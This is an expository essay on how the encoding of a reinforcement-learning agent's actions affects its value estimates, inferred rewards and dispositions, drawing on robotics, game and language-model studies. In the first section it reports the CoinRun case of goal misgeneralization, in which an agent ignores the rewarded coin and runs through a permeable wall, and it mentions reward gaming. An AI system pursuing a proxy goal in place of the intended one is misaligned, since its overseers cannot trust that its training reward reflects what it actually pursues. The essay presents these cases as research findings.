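# How the encoding of an agent's actions shapes the values it learns

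## What an action encoding is and what it can mean for an agent to learn values

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Someone must choose what form the actions take before training starts. A program that drives a car could pick from a short list of labelled manoeuvres, output a number for steering, write a sentence, or send a structured command to another program. The *action space* is the set of options the agent can choose from at each step, and the *action encoding* is the form those options take for the agent.

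Engineers tend to choose the encoding by intuition. In *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020) looked at competitions built on the video games Doom and Minecraft and found that every top participant had modified the original actions to make learning easier. The participants had little systematic research to guide them. It is harder to say whether such a choice can also affect what an agent comes to value, partly because "values" has three meanings in this field, and a claim can be true under one meaning and false under another.

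### The decision process

Most of the theory rests on the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step in a world with some chance in it. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build it from five parts:

- S, the set of states, meaning the situations the agent can be in;
- A, the set of actions;
- P(s′ | s, a), the transition probabilities: how likely each next state s′ is when the agent takes action a in state s;
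- r(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s;
- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks a reward once for each step of delay.

"Markov" refers to an assumption: the present state and action fix the odds of what comes next, and earlier history adds nothing.

The agent's behaviour is a *policy*, written π(a | s). It is a rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that gives each action a probability in each state. Two functions measure how well a policy does:

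V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and E is the average over possible outcomes when the agent follows π. So V(s) is the expected total future reward from state s, with later rewards counting for less. Q(s, a) is the same total when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.9³, or about 0.73, to the total.

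The agent does not know V or Q at the outset and has to estimate them. Q-learning, which the philosopher Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, uses as the basic case, keeps one number for every pair of state and action and corrects it after each step:

Q_new(s, a) = Q_old(s, a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q_old(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action a′ in the next state. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap the agent closes in each update.

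P, r, π and Q all take an action as an input, so anyone who changes the list A has to restate all four.

### One robot, five encodings

Take a robot that rolls toward an obstacle. It gets past if it goes left or right, and it crashes if it goes straight. Getting past earns a reward of 1 on either side, crashing earns 0, and in the simplest version the robot makes a single decision. Then Q is 1 for left, 1 for right and 0 for straight, and a robot that picks among the three at random has V = 2/3. The same three options can look quite different to a learner:

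| Encoding | Pass on the left | Pass on the right | Go straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Steering number | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Typed command | "left" | "go around on the right-hand side" | "keep going" |
| Planned path (metres across, metres ahead) | (0,0), (−1,1), (−1,2), (0,3) | (0,0), (1,1), (1,2), (0,3) | (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (0,3) |
| Tool call with fields | `steer(side="left", offset_cm=100)` | `steer(side="right", offset_cm=100)` | `steer(side="none", offset_cm=0)` |

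A tool call is a structured message that a language model uses to operate external software. Its schema consists of the names, fields and descriptions that the call must follow.

Similar encodings are used in practice. In Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, a standard exercise in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the agent picks one of three labels. In Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, the agent controls the same car with one number between −1 and 1. Robots that run on vision and language models use many of the other encodings. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) lists eight types of action format for such robots, including sentences (one system produces commands like "move forward 75 cm"), program code, trajectories and raw control commands.

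The labels 0, 1 and 2 are only names, so no two are closer together than any other two, and all six ways of ordering them preserve the relations between them. The steering number places left and right at opposite ends of an axis, with straight exactly halfway between them. The only change that preserves these distances is swapping −1 and +1. Here, "symmetric" means that the labels are interchangeable, and "signed" means that opposite actions are numbers of opposite sign on one axis.

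The distinction between signed actions and bare labels is not standard. Most of the field, including Kanervisto and colleagues, distinguishes discrete from continuous action spaces, which is a similar but different distinction. An engineer can divide a signed axis into negative, zero and positive and give the learner three bare categories, which removes the sign. The sign matters in practice because signed actions can be averaged, while labels have no meaningful average. If one demonstration steers around an obstacle with −1 and another with +1, their average is 0, which steers into it.

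### Five ways to change an encoding

*Relabelling* gives every old action exactly one new name. If we swap 0 and 1 in the first row of the table, a learner that keeps a separate entry for each action provably has the same problem as before. It is less obvious whether this holds for a neural network that already associates something with the names.

*Duplicating or merging options* changes how many labels an option has. If two more labels are added that also mean "left", a robot that picks at random among the five labels goes left three times in five. It now crashes once in five tries instead of once in three, so V rises from 2/3 to 4/5 although nothing on the road has changed. Kanervisto and colleagues built a simpler case of this by adding "bogus" buttons that all do nothing. Merging does the reverse by putting several options under one label. If a single command "pass" leaves the choice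 of side to a lower-level controller, the robot cannot prefer one side.

*Changing granularity* alters how much behaviour counts as one action. The Farama Foundation's driving simulator, highway-env, lets the agent either control the steering directly or choose among five "meta-actions" (change lane left, change lane right, speed up, slow down, or keep the current lane and speed) while automatic controllers steer. With meta-actions, the agent makes fewer decisions before a reward arrives, so the reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ fewer times.

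*Adding or removing options* changes what the agent can do. Minecraft competitors often remove the "sneak" button because the task does not need it, and "backward" because a beginner agent otherwise jitters back and forth. Kanervisto and colleagues note that removing actions speeds up exploration but may limit what the agent can achieve. If the robot loses "right", its best attainable value stays at 1, but if someone then digs a ditch on the left, that value drops to 0.

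*Changing the output format* keeps the option the same but changes how it is written. The sentence "go left" and the tool call in the last row can turn the wheels in the same way. But they are different strings, and the two kinds of string appear in different contexts in the text a language model has learned from.

In practice, changing an action encoding usually changes more than one thing. Farama Foundation's *Car Racing*, for example, has a numerical and a labelled version of the same task, but they allow different behaviours. In the numerical version, the agent sends three numbers at once, for steering, gas and braking. In the labelled version, it picks one of five actions per frame, so it can't steer halfway or steer while accelerating. If agents trained on the two versions drive differently, the cause could be the loss of these options or the loss of the steering value's sign. An experiment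 on encoding has to hold the set of reachable behaviours fixed, or at least report how it changed.

### A language model's output as actions

Language models write in tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes two ways to model this writing as a decision process. In the token reading, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. In the turn reading, the action is the model's complete response, and the next state depends on what a tool, web page or person sends back. *SPIRAL* (2025), a method that trains models by having them play games against themselves, uses the turn reading. So does *Agent-R1* (2025), a training framework in which each action may be plain text, a structured tool call or a mixture.

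Both readings describe the same behaviour, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. They differ in where the states and the value estimates sit. Count each word of the robot's typed commands as one token. Passing on the left then takes one action in the token reading and passing on the right takes six, while in the turn reading each takes one. A robot that has written "go around on the" has taken four actions without settling on a side, and the token reading assigns a value to that half-finished state. (Whether the extra steps should also discount the reward is a separate matter.)

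*SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a task has a single response, the turn reading reduces to a contextual bandit, which is simpler than a full decision process because it has one situation, one choice, one reward and no later state to plan for. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes a problem with the token reading when there are several responses. The state grows by one token at a time within a response but jumps by a whole block of outside text between responses, which makes value estimates noisier.

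The readings differ greatly in practice. In a software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Hu and colleagues classify two widely used training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, as working on tokens, and two others, RLOO and GSPO, as working on whole responses.

### Three senses of "values"

In the narrowest sense, values are *value estimates*, the agent's own predictions V and Q. The *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* (2021) warns against confusing these estimates with the reward, because the reward function specifies the goal, while the value function indicates which actions are good in the long run.

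With *inferred rewards*, the goal is worked out from behaviour rather than the reverse. Rewards are hard to write by hand, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* mentions learning an approximation of the true reward as one alternative. Zhang gives the best-known case for language models, InstructGPT, whose developers trained a reward model on human preferences and then used its scores to train the language model.

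The inference needs an assumption about how choices relate to rewards. A common one is the Boltzmann choice model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Suppose a person steers the robot left nine times out of ten and right once. Under this model, the reward for left exceeds the reward for right by ln 9, or about 2.2. The choices determine only this difference, because adding 5 to both rewards would leave the model's predictions unchanged.

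More data does not always show which reward explains an agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give two reasons from earlier work: some changes to a reward, such as rescaling, do not change how it ranks policies, and some behaviour is optimal under two rewards that rank policies differently. For example, a robot that always passes an obstacle on the left fits both a reward for getting past the obstacle and a reward for going left. Its behaviour could distinguish the two rewards only if the left side were blocked.

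A *disposition* is a tendency to favour certain outcomes, including in situations not seen in training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured dispositions in 108 agents that had learned to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They put each agent into 276 new kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, and counted which object it reached first over 100 runs. They then used the Boltzmann model to fit one score per object. The scores correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fit, although nothing in training had required the agents' choices to be consistent. These scores are an inferred reward, and it is legitimate to use them to summarise a disposition as long as they are not mistaken for the reward used in training.

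There is good reason to look at a language model's behaviour before asking it about its values. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) defines AI values as "behavioural traits expressible through LLM generations". In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' descriptions of themselves predicted their behaviour worse (+0.24) than other models' self-descriptions did (+0.35). Behaviour is also an imperfect measure. *STONIC* (2026) compared ratings, choices and free text and found that they do not yet support one value profile per model. Even reordering the options changed the choices.

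A single agent's values can differ depending on which of these senses is used. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the only reward is a coin. During training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Its value estimates were highest near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, leaving the states it had rated highest. So the agent was rewarded for getting the coin, gave its highest value estimates to states near the wall, and was disposed to move right. The result fits the argument of *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, that reward shapes the computations inside an agent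 and need not become what the agent pursues.

Aronowitz proposes that an agent's values can also lie in how it divides up its options and situations. In Aronowitz's example, Masha has given up religious observance in thought and feeling but still plans lunch by asking "meat or dairy?" Someone who asks "spicy or not?" is working on a different problem and may well eat a different lunch. Aronowitz argues that such divisions are part of what valuing is for people, but accepts that they merely reflect the reward in a machine whose designer fixes the reward and then derives the best division from it. The action encoding in a trained system could be part of the system's valuing or merely reflect its reward, since designers also take encodings from an existing game, tool or language model.

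There are three views of how an action encoding relates to an agent's values. The first is that the encoding changes how fast and how reliably the agent learns, while the reward determines what it aims at. The second is that the encoding is part of the objective, because the list of available actions and the size of one action affect the quantity that training maximizes or that an observer infers. The third is that the encoding affects how the agent generalizes. Many policies earn the same reward in training, and the form of the actions helps determine which of them the agent learns.

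## The view that encoding changes how fast an agent learns, not what it aims at

In a decision process, the reward usually depends on what happens. The robot from the previous section earns 1 for getting past the obstacle, whether its action was encoded as the label 0, the number −1 or the words "go left". People who hold the first view conclude that a bad encoding can slow learning or even prevent it, but can't make a different policy the best one. This has been proved for value estimates when the encoding only renames the actions, but it is an empirical claim for the encodings engineers choose between, and the evidence there is more mixed.

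### Renaming and the optimal policy

Let f(a) be the new name of action a. The renamed process keeps the old states and discount factor, and its transitions and rewards move with the names:

P_f(s′ | s, f(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)

r_f(s, f(a)) = r(s, a)

Write Q*(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which ties the value of an action to the value of the best action in the next state:

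Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q*(s′, b)

The sum runs over all next states s′. Now copy each old value to the new name, which gives a function G with G(s, f(a)) = Q*(s, a). Putting G into the right-hand side of the renamed process's Bellman equation gives:

r_f(s, f(a)) + γ Σ P_f(s′ | s, f(a)) max_c G(s′, c)

= r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q*(s′, b)

= Q*(s, a) = G(s, f(a))

The rewards and transitions match by definition. The two maxima match because every new name c belongs to exactly one old action b, so they are taken over the same numbers. G therefore solves the renamed equation. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so G gives the optimal Q-values of the renamed process. Renaming therefore doesn't change which actions are best.

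Suppose there is a ditch on the robot's left, so that turning left (label 0) is worth 0 and turning right (label 1) is worth 1. If an engineer swaps the two labels, turning right becomes label 0 but is still worth 1, so the best robot still turns right. The proof also holds if f differs from state to state, which will matter for robot arms and legs.

Renaming has the same effect on suboptimal policies. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that when two actions swap their effects, every policy has a counterpart that performs equally well on any measure that depends on the policy only through the state-to-state transitions it produces. Joosten and Küfer (2022), in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*, go further and count two processes as equivalent if relabelling states and actions turns one into the other,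 since their optimal policies then match one for one.

### What the proof needs

The argument assumes that the old and new actions correspond one-to-one, that the objective is defined without reference to the action set, and that the learner either reaches the optimum or treats all action names alike.

The map must be one-to-one because merging different options can remove the best one. Merging options that do exactly the same thing is safe, at least for the optimum. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) restates a theorem that Ravindran and Barto published in 2001: solve the smaller, merged process, spread each action's probability evenly over the actions merged into it, and the result is optimal in the original process. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) gives the matching statement for values, which is that merged pairs of state and action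 share the same optimal Q. (Duplicates can still matter to a learner whose objective rewards it for spreading its choices over the list, which belongs to the second view.)

The condition on the objective fails easily in practice, because engineers often add a penalty on the size of a command. Suppose the robot's reward is reduced by 0.1 times the square of its steering number. On the signed scale, left and right are each worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and straight is worth 0. If left, right and straight are renamed 0, 1 and 2 and the penalty formula stays the same, left is worth 1, right 0.9 and straight −0.4. The robot used to be indifferent between left and right, and now it gets more reward by going left. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that each action keeps its reward when it is renamed, whereas here the rewards changed because the penalty was calculated from the new numbers.

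The names of the actions don't affect a learner that keeps a table with one entry per action, all starting at zero, as long as it breaks ties at random. But a learner that works on a signed scale is affected by where each action sits on that scale. Suppose the robot draws its steering number from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and any number between −0.5 and 0.5 means straight. Before training, it goes straight about 90% of the time and gets past the obstacle about one time in ten. If the engineer swaps "left" and "straight" on the axis, the same untrained robot goes left about 90% of the time and gets past in about 95% of tries. The optimal values are the same under both encodings, but with the second the robot has almost nothing left to learn. Even methods for analysing decision processes can depend on names. Joosten and Küfer note that bisimulation, a standard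 way of grouping equivalent states, compares actions by name and so misses the rotations and reflections in tic-tac-toe and Go.

Of the two ways to meet this last condition, reaching the optimum fixes the value estimates but not the behaviour when several policies tie. The robot can pass on either side for a reward of 1, so a perfect learner might always go left under one encoding and always right under another. Only a learner that treats all names alike is as likely to end up with each habit after a renaming as before it. The theorem therefore supports the first view more strongly for value estimates than for dispositions.

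### Robot commands and the starting point of learning

Researchers have compared action encodings most thoroughly in robotics, where the usual choice is between commands for position, velocity and torque (the turning force a motor applies at a joint). An early study, *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL* (Peng and van de Panne, 2016), compared these three and commands to artificial muscles in simulated figures that imitated walking cycles. *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks* (Varin, Grossman and Kuindersma, 2019) tested four encodings on peg insertion, hammering and pushing, and found that the agent needed significantly fewer samples when its commands set targets for the robot's hand and a controller worked out the forces.

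It is less obvious that these encodings can be renamings of one another. Eßer (2025), in *Guided Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Control*, writes all the common ones as special cases of a single formula:

τ = c₁q + c₂q̇ + c₃a + c₄h

Here τ is the torque, q the joint's angle, q̇ its speed, a the network's output and h the sum of its earlier outputs. The choice of encoding sets the four coefficients. With fixed gains K_p and K_d, which determine how hard the controller corrects an error, the three basic cases are:

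- position: τ = K_p(a − q) − K_d q̇
- velocity: τ = K_d(a − q̇)
- torque: τ = a

In any one state, q and q̇ are fixed, so each line gives every torque exactly one output a. Switching encodings therefore renames the outputs, in a way that differs from state to state, and the proof applies. This holds only if the limits on the outputs allow the same torques under each encoding and the controller computes the torque only once per decision of the network.

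The encodings still differ before any learning has happened. An untrained network tends to output numbers near zero. If a knee is bent half a radian (about 29 degrees) away from its resting angle and K_p is 20 newton-metres per radian, an output of 0 under position commands means "return to the resting angle" and produces 10 newton-metres of torque in that direction. Under torque commands, the same output produces no torque, and the leg sags. The robot using position commands therefore starts out wobbling around a standing pose while the other starts out on the floor, and they collect very different experience. Eßer treats the four coefficients as a last layer of the network whose weights an engineer has set by hand. This lets researchers ask whether an encoding helps because of the network's structure or because of where learning starts.

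Eßer, Margolis and colleagues (2025), in *Action Space Design in Reinforcement Learning for Robot Motor Skills*, studied a robot with wheeled legs, a four-legged robot and a set of simulated tasks. They concluded that better initialization and the robot's behaviour between timesteps explain much of the practical effect of the encoding. The behaviour between timesteps is a case where changing the encoding does more than rename the actions. On evoBOT, the two-wheeled robot in Eßer's dissertation, the network made 200 decisions a second while the motor control ran at 1,000 steps a second. A position or velocity controller can therefore change the torque five times within one decision, while a torque command stays fixed until the next decision.

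In the Lamarr Institute's *Action Space Design*, Eßer and Margolis also report that the two physical robots showed opposite trends for the same locomotion objective. Position commands suit joints that should stay near some angle, and torque commands suit joints that must keep turning, like wheels. Adjusting the initial exploration narrowed the gap between encodings considerably on some tasks but not on others. Good policies could often be transferred from one encoding to another with similar results, for instance by training a second network to imitate the first. This transfer is some of the best experimental support for the first view. If a policy found with position commands works about as well when rewritten as torques, then the torque encoding made that policy harder to find without ruling it out or making it worse.

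Initialization is only part of the explanation, and the rest is poorly understood. Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents with the three basic encodings on standard simulated tasks, ten runs each, and found that none was best on every task. On Reacher, a simple two-joint arm, torque commands did worst. A plot of the training loss around the trained network showed a rugged surface for torque, with many local optima. On a walking task, however, the surfaces for torque and another encoding looked alike, yet torque did markedly better. The researchers also compared the usual estimates of the updates, based on 64 samples, with ones based on ten million, and found that on Reacher the better encodings had less accurate updates.

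### Buttons in video games

Kanervisto and colleagues trained agents on several games with different versions of the controls. For six Atari games, they did five training runs with each of three versions: the full set of 18 joystick actions, a minimal set with only the actions the game needs, and the joystick and fire button as two separate choices. On average, scores did not clearly differ between versions, as this view predicts when the action sets allow the same behaviour.

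There were two exceptions. In *MsPacman*, the agent with separate joystick and button choices scored almost a quarter higher than the others. In *Enduro*, a racing game, both versions with all the buttons beat the minimal one, even though the extra buttons did nothing the minimal set couldn't. The best attainable score was therefore the same under all three, so a defender of the first view has to attribute the difference to learning. That is plausible, but Kanervisto and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. With five runs each, some of the difference may also be chance.

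Their results for the strategy game *StarCraft II* are a clearer case of an encoding that changes learning but not the optimum. At any moment most of the game's commands are unavailable and choosing one of them has no effect, so hiding them takes nothing useful away from the agent. Hiding them made no difference in two small scenarios, improved performance significantly in a third, and was crucial for learning at all in a fourth, where the agent had to build an army. "How fast" therefore understates the effect of the encoding, since an agent that learns too slowly won't learn the task within its training budget.

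Some of the study's comparisons don't test the view. In *Doom*, agents with more buttons did better in the harder scenarios, but agents with the smallest set could turn only left, so they also had fewer abilities. Results for numerical controls also depended on the software library. In a simple task of walking to a goal, agents that output an exact direction learned slowest of all with one library, but with another they learned faster than agents with tank-style controls (turn, then drive).

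### Imitating demonstrations with a robot arm

The largest real-world comparison uses imitation instead of reward. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, trained over 500 models to copy demonstrations and ran more than 13,000 trials on physical robots. They varied whether commands specified joint angles or the position of the hand, and whether those commands were absolute targets or "deltas", meaning changes from the current position. A trial earned partial credit for progress, for example 0.5 for touching a cup and 1 for lifting it. The scores below, out of 100, are averages over all the tasks for two training methods. Regression predicts one movement directly, while flow matching learns to turn random noise into a movement and can represent several different good ones.

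| Training method and command | Absolute | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, hand position | 63.4 | 78.4 |
| Regression, joint angles | 71.2 | 79.7 |
| Flow matching, hand position | 71.9 | 82.9 |
| Flow matching, joint angles | 79.6 | 88.0 |

Deltas performed best in all four rows. Joint angles worked better than hand positions overall, but hand positions worked better in some tests that involved learning across different robots or starting from a pretrained model.

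One comparison within this study comes close to a pure renaming. The models predicted 60 movements at a time, covering two seconds. Each delta can be measured from the previous predicted position or from the position at the start of the two seconds. Adding up the step-by-step deltas gives the deltas from the start, so any plan can be converted exactly from one form to the other. Deltas from the start nevertheless did better, by more than 10% on average. Feng and colleagues attribute this to errors adding up, since a mistake in the first step-by-step delta shifts every later position. They show that in the worst case the total error grows by a factor of about (2k + 1)/π for k movements, which is about 39 when k is 60. With deltas from the start, the factor stays at 1. A model that made no errors would do equally well with either form, so the difference comes entirely from imperfect learning.

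If encodings affected only the speed of learning, one might expect more training to close the gaps. Feng and colleagues raised the number of demonstrations from 100 to 500 and the training time from 600 to 1,200 passes through the data. Deltas stayed ahead, sometimes narrowly, and the advantage of joint angles over hand positions grew. A defender can answer that the theorem doesn't yet apply to these models, because none was close to error-free. This is true, but it also means the theorem has little bearing on the robots people can actually build.

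### Same success, different movements

Most of these studies measure success at the training task, which is weak evidence about an agent's goals. The CoinRun agent in the previous section scored well in training, although it was disposed to run to the right-hand end of the level. Agents trained with different encodings could score equally and still have different dispositions, or have the same disposition despite unequal scores. Some of the robotics studies also recorded how the robots moved, which provides a little more evidence about their goals.

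Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, trained over 250 agents to reach for a point or push a box, using 13 encodings. One was torque. The other twelve combined joint or hand commands, positions or velocities, and either direct targets or one of two kinds of increment. Training took place in simulation, and the best three of the five agents for each encoding then ran on a real arm. Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, used the same model of arm with a camera on its wrist and compared four encodings for picking up and pushing a block. In simulation, all four picked up the block in 98% to 100% of attempts. The pairs below had nearly equal success but moved quite differently. (Jerk measures how abruptly acceleration changes.)

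| Task | Encoding | Success | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, simulated (Aljalbout and colleagues) | Joint positions | 100% | 100% of steps broke a motion limit |
| | Joint velocities | 100% | 0% of steps broke a motion limit |
| Pushing, real arm (Aljalbout and colleagues) | Hand-position increments | 73% | 99% of steps broke a motion limit |
| | Hand-velocity increments | 74% | 6% of steps broke a motion limit |
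| Picking, real arm (Azimi and colleagues) | Joint-position increments | 100% | 2.12 s, jerk 52.59 m/s³ |
| | Joint velocities | 100% | 3.58 s, jerk 16.03 m/s³ |

Joint velocities and joint positions were the two encodings that reached the target every time in simulation. On the real arm, joint velocities still succeeded in 100% of attempts, but joint positions succeeded in only 6%. A position command can move a joint's target position across its whole range in a single step. The simulator allowed such jumps, but a limiter in the real arm's safety software slowed them down, so the arm no longer moved as it had in training. When Aljalbout and colleagues added the same limiter to the simulator, learning got much worse.

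These habits matter for the first view because the agents were equally successful while differing in something the success score did not measure. But they are weak evidence of different values, because much of the difference comes from the controller between the network and the motors. Azimi and colleagues explain that a position controller multiplies small fluctuations in the network's output, whereas velocity commands add up over time, which smooths the fluctuations. They also found that agents with position-based commands hit the block less forcefully when pushing it, which they attribute to a softer controller setting, not to anything the agents had learned about avoiding contact. Similarly, Eßer's evoBOT kept close to the commanded average speed with either velocity or torque commands, but balanced more smoothly and used less energy with torque because its velocity controller was inaccurate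 at low speeds.

On the real arm, the agent that commanded small changes in the hand's position and orientation had a habit that looks more like a preference. It often dragged the block toward the robot's base before lifting it. Azimi and colleagues limited how far back the hand could go, but the agent still succeeded in only 42% of trials. They suspect the cause is small mismatches between the simulated and the real arm, which affect every joint when this encoding converts hand positions into joint angles. If so, the dragging was an error in carrying out the policy and should be absent in simulation, whereas dragging in simulation would mean the agent had learned to do it.

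## The view that encoding is part of the objective

The proof that renaming leaves the best policy unchanged applies only when the objective doesn't refer to the action set. In many training methods it does, by design, because the objective includes a bonus for acting randomly, which keeps the agent trying alternatives instead of settling on the first thing that works. The bonus measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the list of actions, so an engineer who edits the list also changes what the agent is trained to maximize.

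### The entropy bonus

The usual measure of randomness is entropy. For the actions available in one state, it is:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

Entropy is 0 if the policy always picks the same action, and it reaches its maximum of ln n if the policy picks evenly among n actions. With the bonus, the agent maximizes

Σ π(a) Q(a) + α H(π)

where α is now the weight of the bonus, not the learning rate. To find the best policy, keep the probabilities summing to 1 with a multiplier λ and set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero:

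Q(a) − α ln π(a) − α + λ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/α):

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(b)/α)

This formula has the same form as the Boltzmann choice model, but here it follows from an objective rather than from an assumption about how people choose. It also holds over several steps, as long as Q includes the bonuses the agent will receive later.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019) point out in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that an agent that follows this formula doesn't maximize expected reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 for passing on the left and 0.9 for passing on the right. Without a bonus, the optimal policy always goes left. With α = 0.1, it goes right 27% of the time. Eysenbach and Levine prove that such a policy can be optimal for a different problem, in which the reward is uncertain or an adversary chooses it.

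### One name for left, three for right

Suppose k names on the list lead to the same outcome, worth Q. Each has weight exp(Q/α), so together they have:

k exp(Q/α) = exp((Q + α ln k)/α)

Giving an outcome k names is equivalent to keeping one name and raising the outcome's reward by α ln k, because the agent would produce the outcome equally often in either case.

Suppose the robot in the obstacle example can go only left or right, and each earns a reward of 1. With one name for each side, the robot goes left half the time. If an engineer adds two more names for "right", each of the four names gets a probability of 1/4, so the robot goes left only a quarter of the time. Restoring the balance would require an extra reward of α ln 3, or about 1.1α, for going left. With α = 0.1, the extra names outweigh a small difference in reward: if right earned only 0.95, the robot would still go right about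 65% of the time.

A smaller α weakens this effect when the rewards differ. When they are equal, α cancels out and the number of names determines the split, which stays at 1/4 and 3/4 however small the bonus is.

Value estimates also change, because the most the robot can collect in reward and bonus combined rises from 1 + α ln 2 to 1 + α ln 4. A robot that plans ahead would therefore favour a junction with many names over one with few, even if the roads were identical.

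One-for-one renaming is still harmless, because entropy depends only on the probabilities and not on what the actions are called. (The same ln k appears when an observer uses the Boltzmann model to infer rewards from people's choices.)

### Redundant actions in experiments

*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) tested duplicate actions in a small world of four rooms. The agent starts in the bottom right corner and earns a reward only if it reaches the top left corner within 100 steps. It can move in four directions, but its action list contains n copies of "right". As n grew, soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that maximizes reward plus entropy, stayed near the start and failed to reach the goal.

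To fix this, Baram and colleagues measure the entropy of the next state. They replace the usual bonus for an action, −ln π(a), with −ln[π(a) + η(a)], where η(a) is the total probability of all other actions that lead to the same next state. In the obstacle example, the robot then goes left half the time again, however it divides the other half among the three names for right. To find the duplicates, they trained a network to guess the agent's action from the states before and after it. The agent with this bonus reached the goal.

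The experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of a changed objective from that of slow learning. With 35 copies of "right", an untrained agent that picks evenly from the list goes right in 35 of every 38 steps on average, so it may never find the reward even without a bonus. Some of the other results concern learning alone. On Atari games, Baram and colleagues offered every pair of consecutive joystick actions as a single action, and found that grouping duplicates helped a learner with no entropy bonus. On simulated robots, their correction to soft actor-critic helped when rewards were sparse but made little difference when they were frequent. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) also treat redundancy as an exploration problem in *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation*, where they estimate what each action causes and suppress the redundant ones.

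Language models are an extreme case, because they choose from many thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point in a sentence. If m of n actions are the best ones, the bonus lowers the optimal policy's reward by at most α ln(n/m). This is because a policy that spreads evenly over the m best actions earns the highest reward plus a bonus of α ln m. The optimal policy under the bonus must do at least as well in total, and its own bonus can't exceed α ln n. With 100,000 actions and a single best one, the limit is about 11.5α.

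*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) proves a version of this bound for whole responses. The possible loss grows with the length of the response. In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, Shen found that an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when 5 or fewer were.

In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with an entropy bonus weight of 0.005. By step 40, the model was choosing almost evenly from its whole vocabulary and writing mostly meaningless text. A weight of 0.001 did not cause this.

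The model's collapse into gibberish looks like a failure of learning rather than a better way to score under the new objective. In the formula Jiang and colleagues give, the bonus is an average over tokens. Even with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, entropy can't exceed ln 200,000, or about 12.2, so gibberish earns a bonus of at most 0.06, while a correct answer earns 1. A model that can solve a fair share of the problems would therefore score lower if it switched to gibberish. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the collapse happens because each random token makes the next one more random.

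Shen responds by calculating the bonus only over tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability, which shortens the list. Jiang and colleagues do the same. With this and two other changes, their model averaged 54.6 on five mathematics benchmarks with majority voting, compared with 49.2 with the ordinary bonus and 48.7 with none.

### Several ways to build the same molecule

An outcome can also get extra weight because several sequences of actions lead to it, even if the list of actions contains no duplicates. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, give the example of a program that builds three molecules out of fragments. It can assemble one of them in two orders and each of the others in one. If all three earn the same reward and there is no discounting, the optimal policy under an entropy bonus makes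 the molecule with two assembly orders half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

Deleu and colleagues prove that a change to the reward removes this bias. For each molecule, an engineer divides a total probability of 1 among the routes that lead to it, then adds α times the natural logarithm of each route's share to the reward for that route. If the two routes get 1/2 each, this subtracts α ln 2 from the reward for each, which is exactly the extra reward that the second route had created.

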